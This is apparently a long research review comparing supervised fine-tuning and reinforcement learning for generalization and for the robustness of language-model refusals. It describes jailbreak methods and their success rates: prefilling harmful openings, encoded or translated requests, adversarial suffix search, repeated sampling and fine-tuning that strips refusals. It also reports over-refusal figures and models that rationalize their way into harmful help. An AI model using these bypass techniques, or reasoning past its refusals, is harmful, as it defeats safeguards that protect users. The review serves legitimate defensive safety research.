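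The theory in Hou and colleagues' paper is less favorable to fixed datasets than its experiments are. In its simplified model, each problem has $K$ correct methods, and new problems may require any one of them. RL almost always succeeds on the new problems. SFT succeeds if the required method makes up at least $1/\log K$ of the training examples, and succeeds at most half the time if the method makes up $1/K$ or less. For 100 methods, $1/\log K$ is about 22%, so at most four methods could reach it, though these numbers are only illustrative because the theorem is about very large $K$. Collecting more data in the same proportions wouldn't help, because the condition depends on a method's share of the examples, not their number.

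### Prompts that never change

In the card game of Chu and colleagues, SFT collapsed when the face cards took new values at test time. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, by Xiaofeng Lin and colleagues, attributes this collapse to the training prompts. Every prompt gave the same rule, so the model could ignore the rule and still get every training example right.

They tested this idea with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After SFT with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", a Llama model succeeded 92% of the time. When the prompt told it to use numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols for the same moves, it never succeeded. But when they gave it prompts with the new commands and scored it by the old ones, it succeeded 90% of the time, so the model could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the instructions.

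The remedy was to replace the four commands with random words in every training example and explain those words in the prompt. Success with the unfamiliar commands rose from zero to between 85% and 91%, while success on the original task hardly changed.

In the card game, varied prompts were not enough. The team also tried SFT on examples that spelled out the reasoning before the answer. These are the success rates for the Llama model:

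| Training | Face cards count as 10, as in training (%) | Face cards count as 5 (%) | Face cards count as 11, 12 and 13 (%) | Five cards instead of four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers only | 71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SFT with varied prompts | 82 | 64 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT with written reasoning | 96 | 91 | 86 | 18 |
| SFT with both | 97 | 93 | 89 | 23 |
| RL after a little SFT | 92 | 87 | 76 | 37 |

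Varied prompts taught the model to read the rule, but it still failed when the rule produced numbers above 10, which had never come up in training. SFT needed written reasoning as well to pass this test, which is the one Chu and colleagues used. With varied prompts and written reasoning, SFT beat RL on every test in the table except the one with five cards. On that test, a Qwen model still did better with SFT than with RL, by 29% to 22%.

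The comparison has weaknesses that favor SFT. The written reasoning came from another Qwen model already trained with RL on the same task, so SFT again learned from the output of an RL-trained model. The RL baseline was also weak in some cases. The Llama model solved only 43% of the ordinary Sokoban puzzles after RL, so its low scores on the variants are weak evidence of how RL generalizes. Lin and colleagues also chose the version of each model with the highest average score on the tests themselves.

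For refusal, the closest equivalent of a fixed prompt is a dataset of harmful requests that are all short, direct and in English. A model trained on such data could go wrong in two ways. It could keep giving the trained reply when the meaning has changed, as the Sokoban model did, and so refuse a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, which is over-refusal. It could also fail to give the trained reply when the meaning is the same, which is how a jailbreak succeeds. More varied prompts could plausibly reduce both errors, but the Sokoban experiment demonstrates this only for the first. In the card game, variety helped most with changes similar to those in training, which suggests that adding stories and translations might do little for a kind of harm absent from the data.

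### Whether results from mathematics carry over to refusal

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best support for the data view, but also a reason to doubt that this view applies to safety. The researchers took models that had not yet learned to follow instructions and trained them on about 20,000 mathematics problems, each with long written reasoning from a larger model. After eight passes through the data, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had improved at programming and science as well as mathematics.

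The model's score on a programming benchmark fell from 37.5% to 14.8% in the first 20 training steps, then climbed to 55.1% by step 640. A researcher who stopped early would have concluded that SFT doesn't generalize. The quality of the replies mattered too. When the training data were human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same problems, the programming score ended at 20.4%. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or nothing outside mathematics even from the good data.

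Safety, however, declined. On 300 harmful requests, the attack success rate of the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 20.0% to 53.7%, although the training data contained only mathematics. When Ren and colleagues removed the reasoning from the training replies and kept the final solutions, the rate rose only to 23.3%. After training with the reasoning, the model often began with a warning, then argued that the request might be for educational purposes, and helped. A simple text detector found this kind of self-justification in 67.3% of its replies, up from 6.3% before training. The team hypothesizes that the model had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles and came to treat refusal as another obstacle.

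So the same data made SFT generalize better in reasoning and worse in safety. Advice drawn from training on mathematics, such as adding long written reasoning, could therefore make safety worse if the reasoning is not about safety.

This result may also explain a finding that seems to favor RL. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models gave harmful replies before and after learning mathematics or programming. The rate fell by about 3 percentage points after RL and rose by about 25 after SFT. But the two SFT models were ready-made reasoning models trained on different data from the RL models. Ren and colleagues' finding suggests that long reasoning in the SFT data could account for much of the rise. They also compared SFT with RL using the same problems and number of updates, and SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks. Safety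 scores for the RL models in that comparison could have settled the matter, but they didn't report any.

There is another obstacle to applying the mathematics results to refusal. SFT caught up with RL completely only after Hou and colleagues added the 98,000 wrong replies. Those replies were useful because most of them contained largely correct steps (91% of a sample according to one grading model, 82% according to another). In refusal training, a wrong reply is one that helps with a harmful request, so SFT on wrong replies would teach the model to help. Adding more safe replies instead might work, because the score hardly changed (43.4 against 43.7) when Hou and colleagues replaced about 10,000 of the wrong replies with new correct ones.

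### What this view predicts for refusal

If the training data decide how easily refusal breaks, SFT and RL models should not differ in this when they are trained with the same prompts, number of replies and source of replies. Both models should have similar attack success rates on jailbreaks, rewordings, other languages and new kinds of harm, at similar rates of over-refusal. Two SFT models trained on very different data should also differ more than an SFT model and an RL model trained on matched data.

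A fair test could start from two copies of one model and 1,000 harmful prompts. Suppose RL samples eight replies to each prompt, and 5,000 of the 8,000 replies are safe. The SFT copy should train on those 5,000 safe replies rather than on 1,000 refusals from another model. Hou and colleagues matched the number of correct replies to each problem but took them from the finished RL model, which had already learned from its mistakes. A stricter test would use the replies sampled during RL training.

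How to match the amount of training is less clear. Hou and colleagues found that new replies help more than repeated ones, but Ren and colleagues found that eight passes through 2,500 examples worked better than one pass through 20,000, with the same number of updates. A test of refusal should therefore compare the two copies at several points in training, preferably at points where they refuse plainly worded requests equally often.

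If the RL copy still had a lower attack success rate after all this, the most likely cause would be the 3,000 harmful replies, which RL can learn from and SFT can't.

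## The case that both methods leave the same weakness

Some researchers trace the weakness of refusal to causes that SFT and RL share. They argue that both methods teach a model to begin its reply with a refusal when a request resembles those in its safety training. But the model does not learn to stop once it has started a harmful reply, or to recognize a harmful request in every form it can understand. If they are right, switching from SFT to RL would do little to fix either problem.

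### Jailbreaks that don't depend on the training method

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work, which they call competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

A chat model is trained to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict. One type of attack tells the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. Instruction training favors following this harmless-looking instruction, and refusals rarely follow such an opening in pretraining text. The attack worked on GPT-4 for 7 of 32 harmful requests, but for only 2 when researchers replaced the phrase with a plain greeting. Another type of attack bans the usual wording of refusals. It worked for 8 of the 32, and for none when the researchers reversed the rules. These numbers are small, but they suggest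 that the content of the instructions matters, not just the presence of extra text.

Mismatched generalization arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. When Wei and colleagues put harmful requests into a standard text encoding, GPT-4 gave harmful replies to 34% of them and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 to 38%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller and less capable model, did so for only 3%, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding.

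Neither explanation depends on whether the model learned to refuse through SFT or RL. Wei and colleagues trace competing objectives to the training objective itself. InstructGPT's version of RLHF, for example, combines the KL penalty with a reward for predicting pretraining text. SFT has no such terms, but it starts from the same pretrained model and usually mixes refusals with ordinary instruction data, so the conflict remains. As for mismatched generalization, the model writes new replies during ordinary RL but no new requests. If none of the training prompts is encoded or in Zulu, neither method trains the model on such requests.

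On this last point, Wei and colleagues are close to the researchers who think the training data determine how easily refusal breaks, since a broader set of prompts should help under either method. But they don't expect more data and larger models to be enough, because a more capable model can interpret more kinds of disguised requests. They argue that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

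For each of the 32 requests, at least one of their attacks worked on GPT-4 and at least one worked on Claude v1.3. Without any disguise, GPT-4 gave a harmful reply to one request and Claude to none. At least one of the three strongest attacks worked on GPT-4 for 96% of a further 317 requests, and on Claude for 99%. Claude refused under every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but other attacks still worked.

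Developers typically trained such models on human preferences or AI feedback, so these results are good evidence that preference training did not prevent jailbreaks in 2023. They don't show whether SFT alone would have done worse. OpenAI and Anthropic kept the details of their training private, so Wei and colleagues could test their own explanations only indirectly.

### Refusals that are only a few tokens deep

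The attack with the agreeable phrase works because whether a model refuses depends heavily on how its reply begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured this dependence in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They call safety alignment "shallow" if it changes a base model's behavior mainly over the first few tokens of a reply, just enough to produce a basic refusal. A base model has finished pretraining but has not been trained to refuse. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, gave the paper one of its three Outstanding Paper awards in 2025.

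The team first tested how much safer a base model becomes when its reply merely begins like a refusal. They gave two base models 330 harmful requests from 11 categories and had GPT-4 judge the replies. Then they repeated the test, starting each reply with a phrase typical of refusals.

| Opening words supplied | Harmful replies, Llama-2-7B base (%) | Harmful replies, Gemma-7B base (%) |
|---|---|---|
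| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

With the longest phrase supplied, the base models were about as safe as the chat versions that Meta and Google had trained to refuse. Without the phrase, those chat versions gave harmful replies 0% and 2.1% of the time, respectively. Pretraining text contains many refusals, and few are followed by the thing refused, so a base model can already complete one. An apology alone works less well, presumably because it can lead to something other than a refusal.

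A developer could therefore make a model look safe just by making a few opening words more likely. The chat models' replies fit this pattern. On the same requests, Llama's chat model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma's began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

To find out whether safety training had changed anything after the opening, Qi and colleagues took a harmful reply to each request, written by a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They gave the base model and the chat model the request $x$ and the first $k-1$ tokens of that reply, written $y_{<k}$, and compared their predictions for token $k$:

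$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Suppose the base model, asked for help breaking into a neighbor's email account, has a 10% chance of opening with a refusal and a 90% chance of opening with an answer, while the chat model's chances are 99% and 1%. The divergence at the first token is then about 2.2. Now suppose that, twenty tokens into a set of instructions, the base model has a 94% chance of continuing them and the chat model has a 95% chance. The divergence there is about 0.001, because safety training has hardly changed what the model does at this point.

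For both Llama and Gemma, the measured divergence between the chat model and the base model was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. Once a harmful reply was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have.

The effect on a whole reply follows from the way probabilities multiply. If $h$ is a harmful reply and $h_1$ its first token, then

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

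Suppose safety training cuts the first factor from 0.9 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.5. The harmful reply becomes 900 times less likely, and a test with plainly worded requests would almost never produce it. But if someone gets the model past the first token, the probability of the harmful reply is still 0.5.

### Getting past the opening

The most direct way to get past a model's opening refusal is prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the reply. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first tokens of a harmful reply, the attack success rate against chat models rose from near zero to over 50%. For Llama, it was 42.1% after five tokens and 57.0% after forty, so most of the increase came within the first five.

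Users of a chatbot often can't write the start of its reply, but other attacks have a similar effect. Some use automated search to find a string of characters that, when added to the request, makes the model likely to open by agreeing. Others sample many replies under different settings until one doesn't open with a refusal. On one set of undisguised harmful requests, sampling had a success rate of 84.3% against the Llama chat model.

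Shallow alignment may also explain why further training removes refusal so quickly. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The loss was highest on the first few tokens of the answers, where the model still gave refusals a high probability, so its predictions for those tokens changed most.

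Harmless data can have the same effect, but milder. Ten steps of training on dialogue summaries raised the rate to 22.1%, and more than 600 steps raised it only to 25.5%. The team hypothesizes that chat models assign very high probability to friendly stock openings, while the new examples begin directly with the answer, so the first updates mostly change how replies begin and damage refusals as a side effect.

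To test this explanation, they penalized changes to the model's predictions, much more strongly for the first five tokens than for the rest. After training on the 100 harmful examples with this penalty, the attack success rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary SFT. A weak penalty on every token lowered the rate only to 86.2%, which supports the idea that the opening matters most. Part of the gain depended on raising the learning rate slowly at the start. Without that step, the rate was 29.1%.

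In the 2025 conference version, Qi and colleagues also acknowledge that shallow alignment doesn't explain every vulnerability. It does little to explain why a model helps with a request in Zulu, for example, when nobody has tampered with the reply. Mismatched generalization better explains this failure to refuse at the first token, while shallow alignment explains why the model doesn't recover a sentence later.

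### Why neither method would train the later tokens

Qi and colleagues explain the pattern separately for each method. In SFT, the model imitates replies written by people, and people don't naturally start explaining how to break into an email account and then refuse. The training data therefore contain refusals at the start of a reply and almost nowhere else, which is a case of exposure bias.

RLHF trains on the model's own replies, which could in principle include harmful openings. But once the model has learned to open with a refusal, harmful openings become very rare. Suppose one occurs in every 1,000 attempts, and RL samples eight replies each time it comes to the email request. On average, a harmful opening will then appear once in every 125 visits to that request. All the other replies get a high reward, regardless of what the model would have done after a different first word.

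The usual order of training makes this worse, because SFT may already have taught the model to refuse most plainly worded harmful requests before RL begins.

This argument is weaker for disguised requests, where the model may still give harmful replies often enough for RL to penalize them. But the model can avoid the penalty by changing only the opening of its replies. Harmful replies then stop appearing in the samples, so RL has nothing left to correct. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* makes a related mathematical argument that covers both SFT and DPO.

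### Training on replies that turn back

If the missing ingredient is practice at recovering, a developer can supply it. Qi and colleagues built examples from a harmful request $x$, a harmful reply $h$ and a refusal $r$. They showed the model the request and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful reply, and trained it to continue with the refusal:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

For the email request, an example might contain the first sentence of the instructions, followed by a refusal. The loss covered only the refusal, so the model didn't learn to write the instructions. Half the time $k$ was zero, which gave an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The team used 256 harmful requests. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on ordinary requests, with its own earlier replies as targets.

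They applied this to the Llama chat model and measured the attack success rate before and after. Each name in the table refers to a set of harmful requests.

| Attack | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling with 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefilling with 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Automated search for added text, HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Automated search for added text, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
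| Sampling under many settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Sampling under many settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The model also stayed about as useful as before. Its replies beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%, and its scores on five other benchmarks barely changed.

This remedy is plain SFT with unusual data. It counts against the idea that SFT can only produce shallow refusals, and it fits the view that the depth of refusal depends on the training data. It also suggests that a comparison of SFT and RL could favor either method, depending on whether the SFT data contain such examples.

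Even with the remedy, automated search succeeded almost a fifth of the time. Training on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate to 55.2%, which is lower than the 88.9% without it but far from safe. Qi and colleagues also had to apply the remedy to a finished chat model, because Meta had not released its safety data or training pipeline, so they couldn't show how well it would work if a developer used it from the beginning.

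Later tests in *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found further problems with this kind of recovery training. The tests used trained versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 2, prefilled with much longer harmful replies. After 500 tokens, the trained Gemma model refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the original model almost never refused. The training therefore still helped well beyond the 100 tokens it covered, but its effect weakened with distance. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions then cut the trained Gemma model's refusal rate after a 100-token prefill from 90% to 10%.

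Recovery training also did little to protect Gemma against attacks that reword the request. One such attack succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 92% on the original model. A model can therefore be good at recovering from a harmful opening written by someone else and still write a harmful reply of its own. On Llama 2, recovery training made the model more robust to attacks in general but also made it refuse more harmless requests. Prateek Mittal, one of Qi's co-authors, says in Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper alignment is necessary for robust defenses but not sufficient.

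### Models trained with both methods

The chat models that Qi and colleagues tested had been through both SFT and preference training, so the study doesn't compare the two methods or show that they leave refusal equally shallow. SFT may have produced the shallow pattern and RLHF left it unchanged. Alternatively, RLHF may have made refusal somewhat deeper than SFT alone would have, or made it shallower by strengthening the stock refusal openings. Measurements on the finished models can't distinguish these possibilities.

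Training matched copies of one base model, one with SFT and one with RL, could distinguish this view from the other two. If both methods leave the same weakness, each copy's divergence from the base model should shrink after the first few tokens, and prefilling should work about equally well on both. Strong evidence against this view would be the RL copy refusing to continue a 20-token harmful opening far more often than the SFT copy, provided that neither had trained on examples of recovering from such openings.

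Such a test would be less informative about new languages and new kinds of harm, where nobody needs to supply a harmful opening. For those, mismatched generalization predicts that both copies will fail on the same kinds of requests, namely those that the base model understands but the safety training didn't cover.

### Whether the pattern holds in newer models

Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in several models from 2024 and 2025, which are newer than Llama 2 and the first Gemma models. On a standard set of harmful requests, prefilling the response with 25 harmful tokens cut refusal rates from about 100% to below 10%, including for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, was more resistant, but its refusal rate fell below 25% after 100 tokens.

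These figures may exaggerate the danger somewhat. Zhang and colleagues searched the next 50 tokens for typical refusal phrases, so a model that changed the subject or gave useless instructions would count as having failed to refuse. Nguyen and colleagues' work on translated requests showed how misleading this kind of judge can be. The fall from nearly 100% to below 10% is so large that I still expect a better judge would find a serious weakness, though perhaps a smaller one.

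Another of their experiments supports the idea that refusal depends on position. Chat software puts a special marker before each of the model's replies. When the researchers inserted this marker again in the middle of a harmful reply, the models often refused. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose back above 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens. The model could evidently still recognize the harm, but it usually refused only at the start of a reply.

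*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to use shallow alignment instead of removing it. Llama and Qwen models wrote a short assessment of what the user wanted, then a decision to comply or refuse, then the reply. In one version, RL rewarded the model for deciding to refuse in harmful conversations and to comply in harmless ones. The share of safe replies in harmful multi-turn conversations rose from 59.9% for the original Llama model to 90.4%, but over-refusal on XSTest also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4%.

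Here RL changed more than the first few tokens. When the researchers compared the model before and after RL, using the same instructions, the two diverged throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, and then less as the reply went on. But the reply still depended heavily on a short piece of text before it. When the researchers forced the decision to be a refusal, even the model from before RL gave a safe reply every time, much like the base models that Qi and colleagues gave a refusal phrase. Forcing the opposite decision made replies less safe, although RL had made the model somewhat resistant to this. The weak point has moved from the first words to the decision, which an ordinary user can't easily change but someone who controls the model's output still can.

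Results for models that reason at length before answering are mixed. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports that in two existing safety-trained models, STAR-1 and SafeChain, divergence from the base model either stayed low or fell steadily during the reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains reasoning models with rewards that a program can check, found that divergence stayed high through both the reasoning and the final answer. It stayed low on ordinary requests.

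That is the clearest sign so far that reward training need not produce a shallow pattern. But divergence measures only how much a model has changed, and Qi and colleagues point out that the change could make its replies either safer or more harmful. A model could also reason quite differently from its base model throughout and still continue a harmful reply that someone else had started.

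## Whether preference and reward training reach later parts of a reply

If refusal is shallow because SFT only imitates, training on preferences or rewards should reach further into a reply. If it is shallow because safety data consist of ordinary refusals, which begin at the first word, a new method would help little and new examples would help a lot. The evidence on SFT and DPO favors the second explanation, but there is much less evidence on RL.

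### Why the rest of a refusal teaches so little

Suppose a developer trains a base model to answer the request about the neighbor's email with "I cannot help you get into someone else's account". The base model would rarely begin this way, but given "I cannot help you get into someone", it would very likely continue with "else's". Training changes a model most where its predictions are poor, so it should mainly change the opening of the reply.

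Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turn this idea into a theorem. They assume that the base model becomes almost certain of every next token once a reply is under way. For any number $\epsilon$, however small, there is a position $t_c$ such that

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) > 1-\epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

The assumption applies to harmful replies as well as refusals, so once the base model has started writing a set of harmful instructions, it also continues confidently.

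To predict the next token, a model gives every possible token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. When one token already has nearly all the probability, small changes in the scores hardly move the probabilities. Lyu and colleagues show that under their assumption this sensitivity is below $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. They also assume that a constant $C$ limits how strongly the scores respond to the model's weights, so the probabilities respond to the weights with a strength below $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. The SFT loss uses the logarithm of the probability, and the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability itself, which here is above $1-\epsilon$. For every late token, then,

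$$\left\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right\| < \frac{C\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}$$

In words, the more certain the model already is of a token, the less that token can change the weights.

SFT raises the score of the correct token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. If a refusal's first token has a probability of 0.3 and its later tokens each have a probability of 0.99, this factor is 0.7 for the first token and 0.01 for each later one. Forty later tokens add up to 0.4, still less than the first token alone. The upper bound is also much higher for the first token, at $3.94C$, than for a later one, at $0.14C$.

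The same reasoning applies to DPO. For one pair of replies, the DPO gradient is the gradient for the refusal minus the gradient for the harmful reply, multiplied by a number between 0 and $\beta$. Both gradients are sums over tokens, and the bound applies to each late token in either reply. DPO should therefore also lower the harmful reply's probability mainly at its opening.

Lyu and colleagues extend the result from one training step to many. If a step barely changes the late predictions, the assumption still nearly holds at the next step, and so on. This argument works only if the total change in the weights stays small.

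### How far the theorem applies

Real models predict the next token with much less certainty than the theorem assumes. Lyu and colleagues measured two Llama base models on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful reply. The average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but leveled off near 0.5 rather than 1. They call this a "soft" version of their assumption and point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings would work equally well.

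At 0.5, however, the bound is $2C$, which is too loose to be useful because no token's gradient can exceed about $1.41C$. The push on such a token is 0.5, close to the 0.7 for the first token in the example. Forty such tokens would together receive many times the push on the first token.

Training on the later tokens of a refusal probably does change the model, but it teaches the model how to phrase the rest of a refusal. The model doesn't learn to turn back from a harmful reply it has already begun because, as Qi and colleagues pointed out, ordinary SFT data contain almost no examples of that. This explanation doesn't assume that the model is already nearly certain of the later tokens.

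An experiment by Lyu and colleagues supports it. They gave the Llama 2 chat model more SFT on the same harmful requests in two versions that differed only in the example replies. One version used ordinary refusals, and the other used refusals that came after 50 tokens of a harmful reply. They then tested each model by starting its replies with harmful text. When that text was 25 tokens long, the attack success rate was 75.3% after training on ordinary refusals and 3.8% after training on delayed ones. At 100 tokens, the rates were 84.3% and 20.9%. The judge only checked for refusal phrases, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

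DPO is harder to analyze because its data do contain the later tokens of harmful replies, and its loss pushes their probability down. This push is weak when a token's probability $p$ is 0.99, but it gets stronger as $p$ falls and $1-p$ grows, whereas the push on a refusal token weakens as the model learns it. The theorem excludes this effect because it assumes that the weights change little overall. With enough training, DPO might affect tokens further into a reply than the theorem suggests.

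The theorem doesn't cover on-policy RL. RL multiplies the same log-probability gradient by a reward, so the gradient would also be small for a token that already has probability 0.99. But if the model sometimes stops partway through its own harmful reply, RL can reward it for stopping, which training on a fixed set of ordinary refusals can't do.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) makes the broader claim that gradients concentrate on early tokens under SFT, DPO and RLHF. One reason it gives is that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive gradients from many parts of the loss. If this is right, later tokens are harder to train under all three methods, though the experiment with refusals after harmful text shows that they can be trained.

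### Why DPO can stop before it has taught a refusal

DPO has another problem, which comes from its loss rather than from the position of the tokens. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, looked at how strongly DPO raises the probability of a refusal $r$ when it is paired with a harmful reply $h$. Apart from a constant, the strength is

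$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\,s_\theta(r)-s_\theta(h)}}$$

where $s_\theta$ is, as before, $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more likely the reply has become since training began. At the start both values are zero and the strength is 0.5.

Suppose the harmful reply is 100 tokens long, and training makes each token 10% less likely while leaving the refusal unchanged. The whole harmful reply becomes about 38,000 times less likely. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value Zhao and colleagues used, the strength of DPO's update falls to about 0.005. DPO has then almost stopped raising the refusal's probability, even though the refusal is no more likely than before training.

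Zhao and colleagues also point out that DPO does not explicitly control the probability of replies outside the preference pair. When it makes the harmful reply less likely, some of the freed probability can go to another unsafe reply.

Their replacement, called DOOR, separates the two jobs:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{<k}) \;-\; \frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(h \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(h \mid x)}\right)$$

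The first term is the recovery training that Qi and colleagues proposed, which teaches the model to refuse after a harmful opening. Its training signal doesn't weaken as the harmful reply becomes less likely. The second term lowers the probability of the harmful reply relative to its probability under a frozen reference model. A variant, W-DOOR, also gives more weight to the most important refusal tokens, such as "cannot". It identifies them by comparing the probabilities of a DPO-trained model with those of the reference model.

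The team trained Llama and Gemma chat models on 400 harmful requests, along with ordinary instructions to keep them useful. The original models wrote the refusals, and jailbroken copies wrote the harmful replies. These are the attack success rates:

| Training | Prefilling, Llama (%) | Prefilling, Gemma (%) | Automated search for added text, Llama (%) | Multi-turn conversation, Llama (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
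| None beyond the original | 54.7 | 34.6 | 30.7 | 52.1 |
| SFT | 7.1 | 1.0 | 14.3 | 51.1 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 6.0 | 13.3 | 52.1 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 0.9 | 9.3 | 48.9 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 0.5 | 9.3 | 44.7 |

SFT resisted prefilling much better than DPO did, but this SFT already included the same recovery training. Adding the second term improved the results only slightly, so most of the protection against prefilling came from imitating the right examples. DPO also improved when it was trained on examples with harmful openings, but less than SFT did.

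Token-by-token measurements are consistent with this. After SFT with harmful openings, the model's predictions diverged from the original model's fairly evenly across token positions, whereas after DPO the divergence was concentrated in the first few tokens. Once a harmful reply had begun, the DPO model gave a refusal a lower probability than the original model did.

This is strong evidence against the idea that shallow refusal is specific to imitation and that training to make bad replies less likely fixes it. It is weaker evidence about RL, which lowers the probability of bad replies the current model itself produces. The starting models had also been through preference training, so the experiment measures what each method adds to a finished chat model.

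The gains didn't extend equally to other attacks. Multi-turn conversations, which build up to the harmful request gradually, succeeded about half the time after both SFT and DPO. The team ran the automated search against the original models and reused the resulting attacks on every trained copy, so an adaptive search might have succeeded more often. On XSTest, the Llama model's refusal rate rose from 40.9% to 45.6% after DPO and to 44.0% after W-DOOR, but fell to 39.6% after SFT. These levels are hard to interpret because the paper counts 350 harmless prompts in a test that has 250, but DPO's weaker protection does not appear to have come with fewer needless refusals.

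### Rewarding the right answer after a safety assessment

*AlphaAlign* presents RL as a fix for shallow alignment. It prompts the model to assess a request's safety in writing before answering. A refusal in the final answer raises the reward if the request is harmful and lowers it if the request is harmless. Answers to harmless requests earn a bonus if their quality is above average. The model also earns a reward for using the required format.

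The reward doesn't depend on whether the assessment is correct, so a sensible assessment raises the reward only if it leads to the right final answer. Developers need to label each training prompt as harmful or harmless, but they don't need to write refusals or examples of safety reasoning.

The experiments compared this method with three others. One was SFT on short refusals, and another, SCoT, was SFT on written safety reasoning followed by an answer. The third, Circuit Breaker, trains the model to disrupt the internal activity that leads to harmful output. Averaged over four sets of jailbreaks, the attack success rates were as follows:

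| Training | Qwen, 3 billion parameters (%) | Llama, 3 billion (%) | Qwen, 7 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 44.0 | 11.7 | 25.3 |
| SFT on short refusals | 11.7 | 8.3 | 1.2 |
| SFT on safety reasoning | 10.8 | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Circuit Breaker | 7.4 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| AlphaAlign | 3.9 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

The smaller Qwen model also improved on harmless but suspicious-looking requests after RL, from 88.9% handled correctly to 91.3%. After SFT on safety reasoning, it handled only 74.9% correctly. The larger Qwen model got slightly worse on such requests after RL, dropping from 96.3% to 93.1%.

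RL could have helped through its reward, or simply by making the model reason before it answers. In the two SFT rows, adding written reasoning changed the attack success rate only a little, and raised it slightly for the larger Qwen model. Reasoning alone therefore doesn't explain the results. But the paper doesn't test RL without reasoning, so it can't show how much the reward would achieve by itself.

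Other differences complicate the comparison. The RL model trained on about 3,000 harmful prompts, fewer than the baselines used from the same collection. That should have put RL at a disadvantage, but it sampled eight replies to each prompt and also had a reward for helpfulness. The scoring may also have favored RL, because it counted any final answer with a stock refusal phrase as safe, and RL had rewarded the model for producing those phrases.

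### Whether the assessment makes refusal deeper

The evidence for "deep" alignment in *AlphaAlign* is weaker than the evidence for its low attack success rates. For each early position in a reply, the test adds up the probabilities that certain words start there. Under jailbreaks that asked for an agreeable opening, safety words such as "illegal" became more likely after RL, and words such as "here", which often introduce harmful help, became less likely. A model trained to begin with a safety assessment would probably show this pattern. The paper doesn't report what happens when someone supplies the beginning of a harmful answer.

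A later test suggests that the assessments may not be very good. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied AlphaAlign to reasoning models in *SAVeR²*. They compared it with STAR-1 (SFT on about 1,000 examples of safety reasoning) and with two standard RL algorithms, PPO and GRPO, which trained the model using a single verdict on whether the reply was safe. The table gives the share of jailbreaks that got a safe reply and a separate score for the safety of the reasoning. Higher is better for both.

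| Training | Safe replies, 7 billion parameters (%) | Reasoning score, 7 billion | Safe replies, 14 billion (%) | Reasoning score, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 53.2 | 24.6 | 56.0 | 38.4 |
| STAR-1 (SFT) | 89.6 | 45.4 | 92.8 | 57.0 |
| AlphaAlign (RL) | 95.2 | 13.0 | 95.6 | 15.1 |
| GRPO (RL) | 99.2 | 27.3 | 95.2 | 40.9 |
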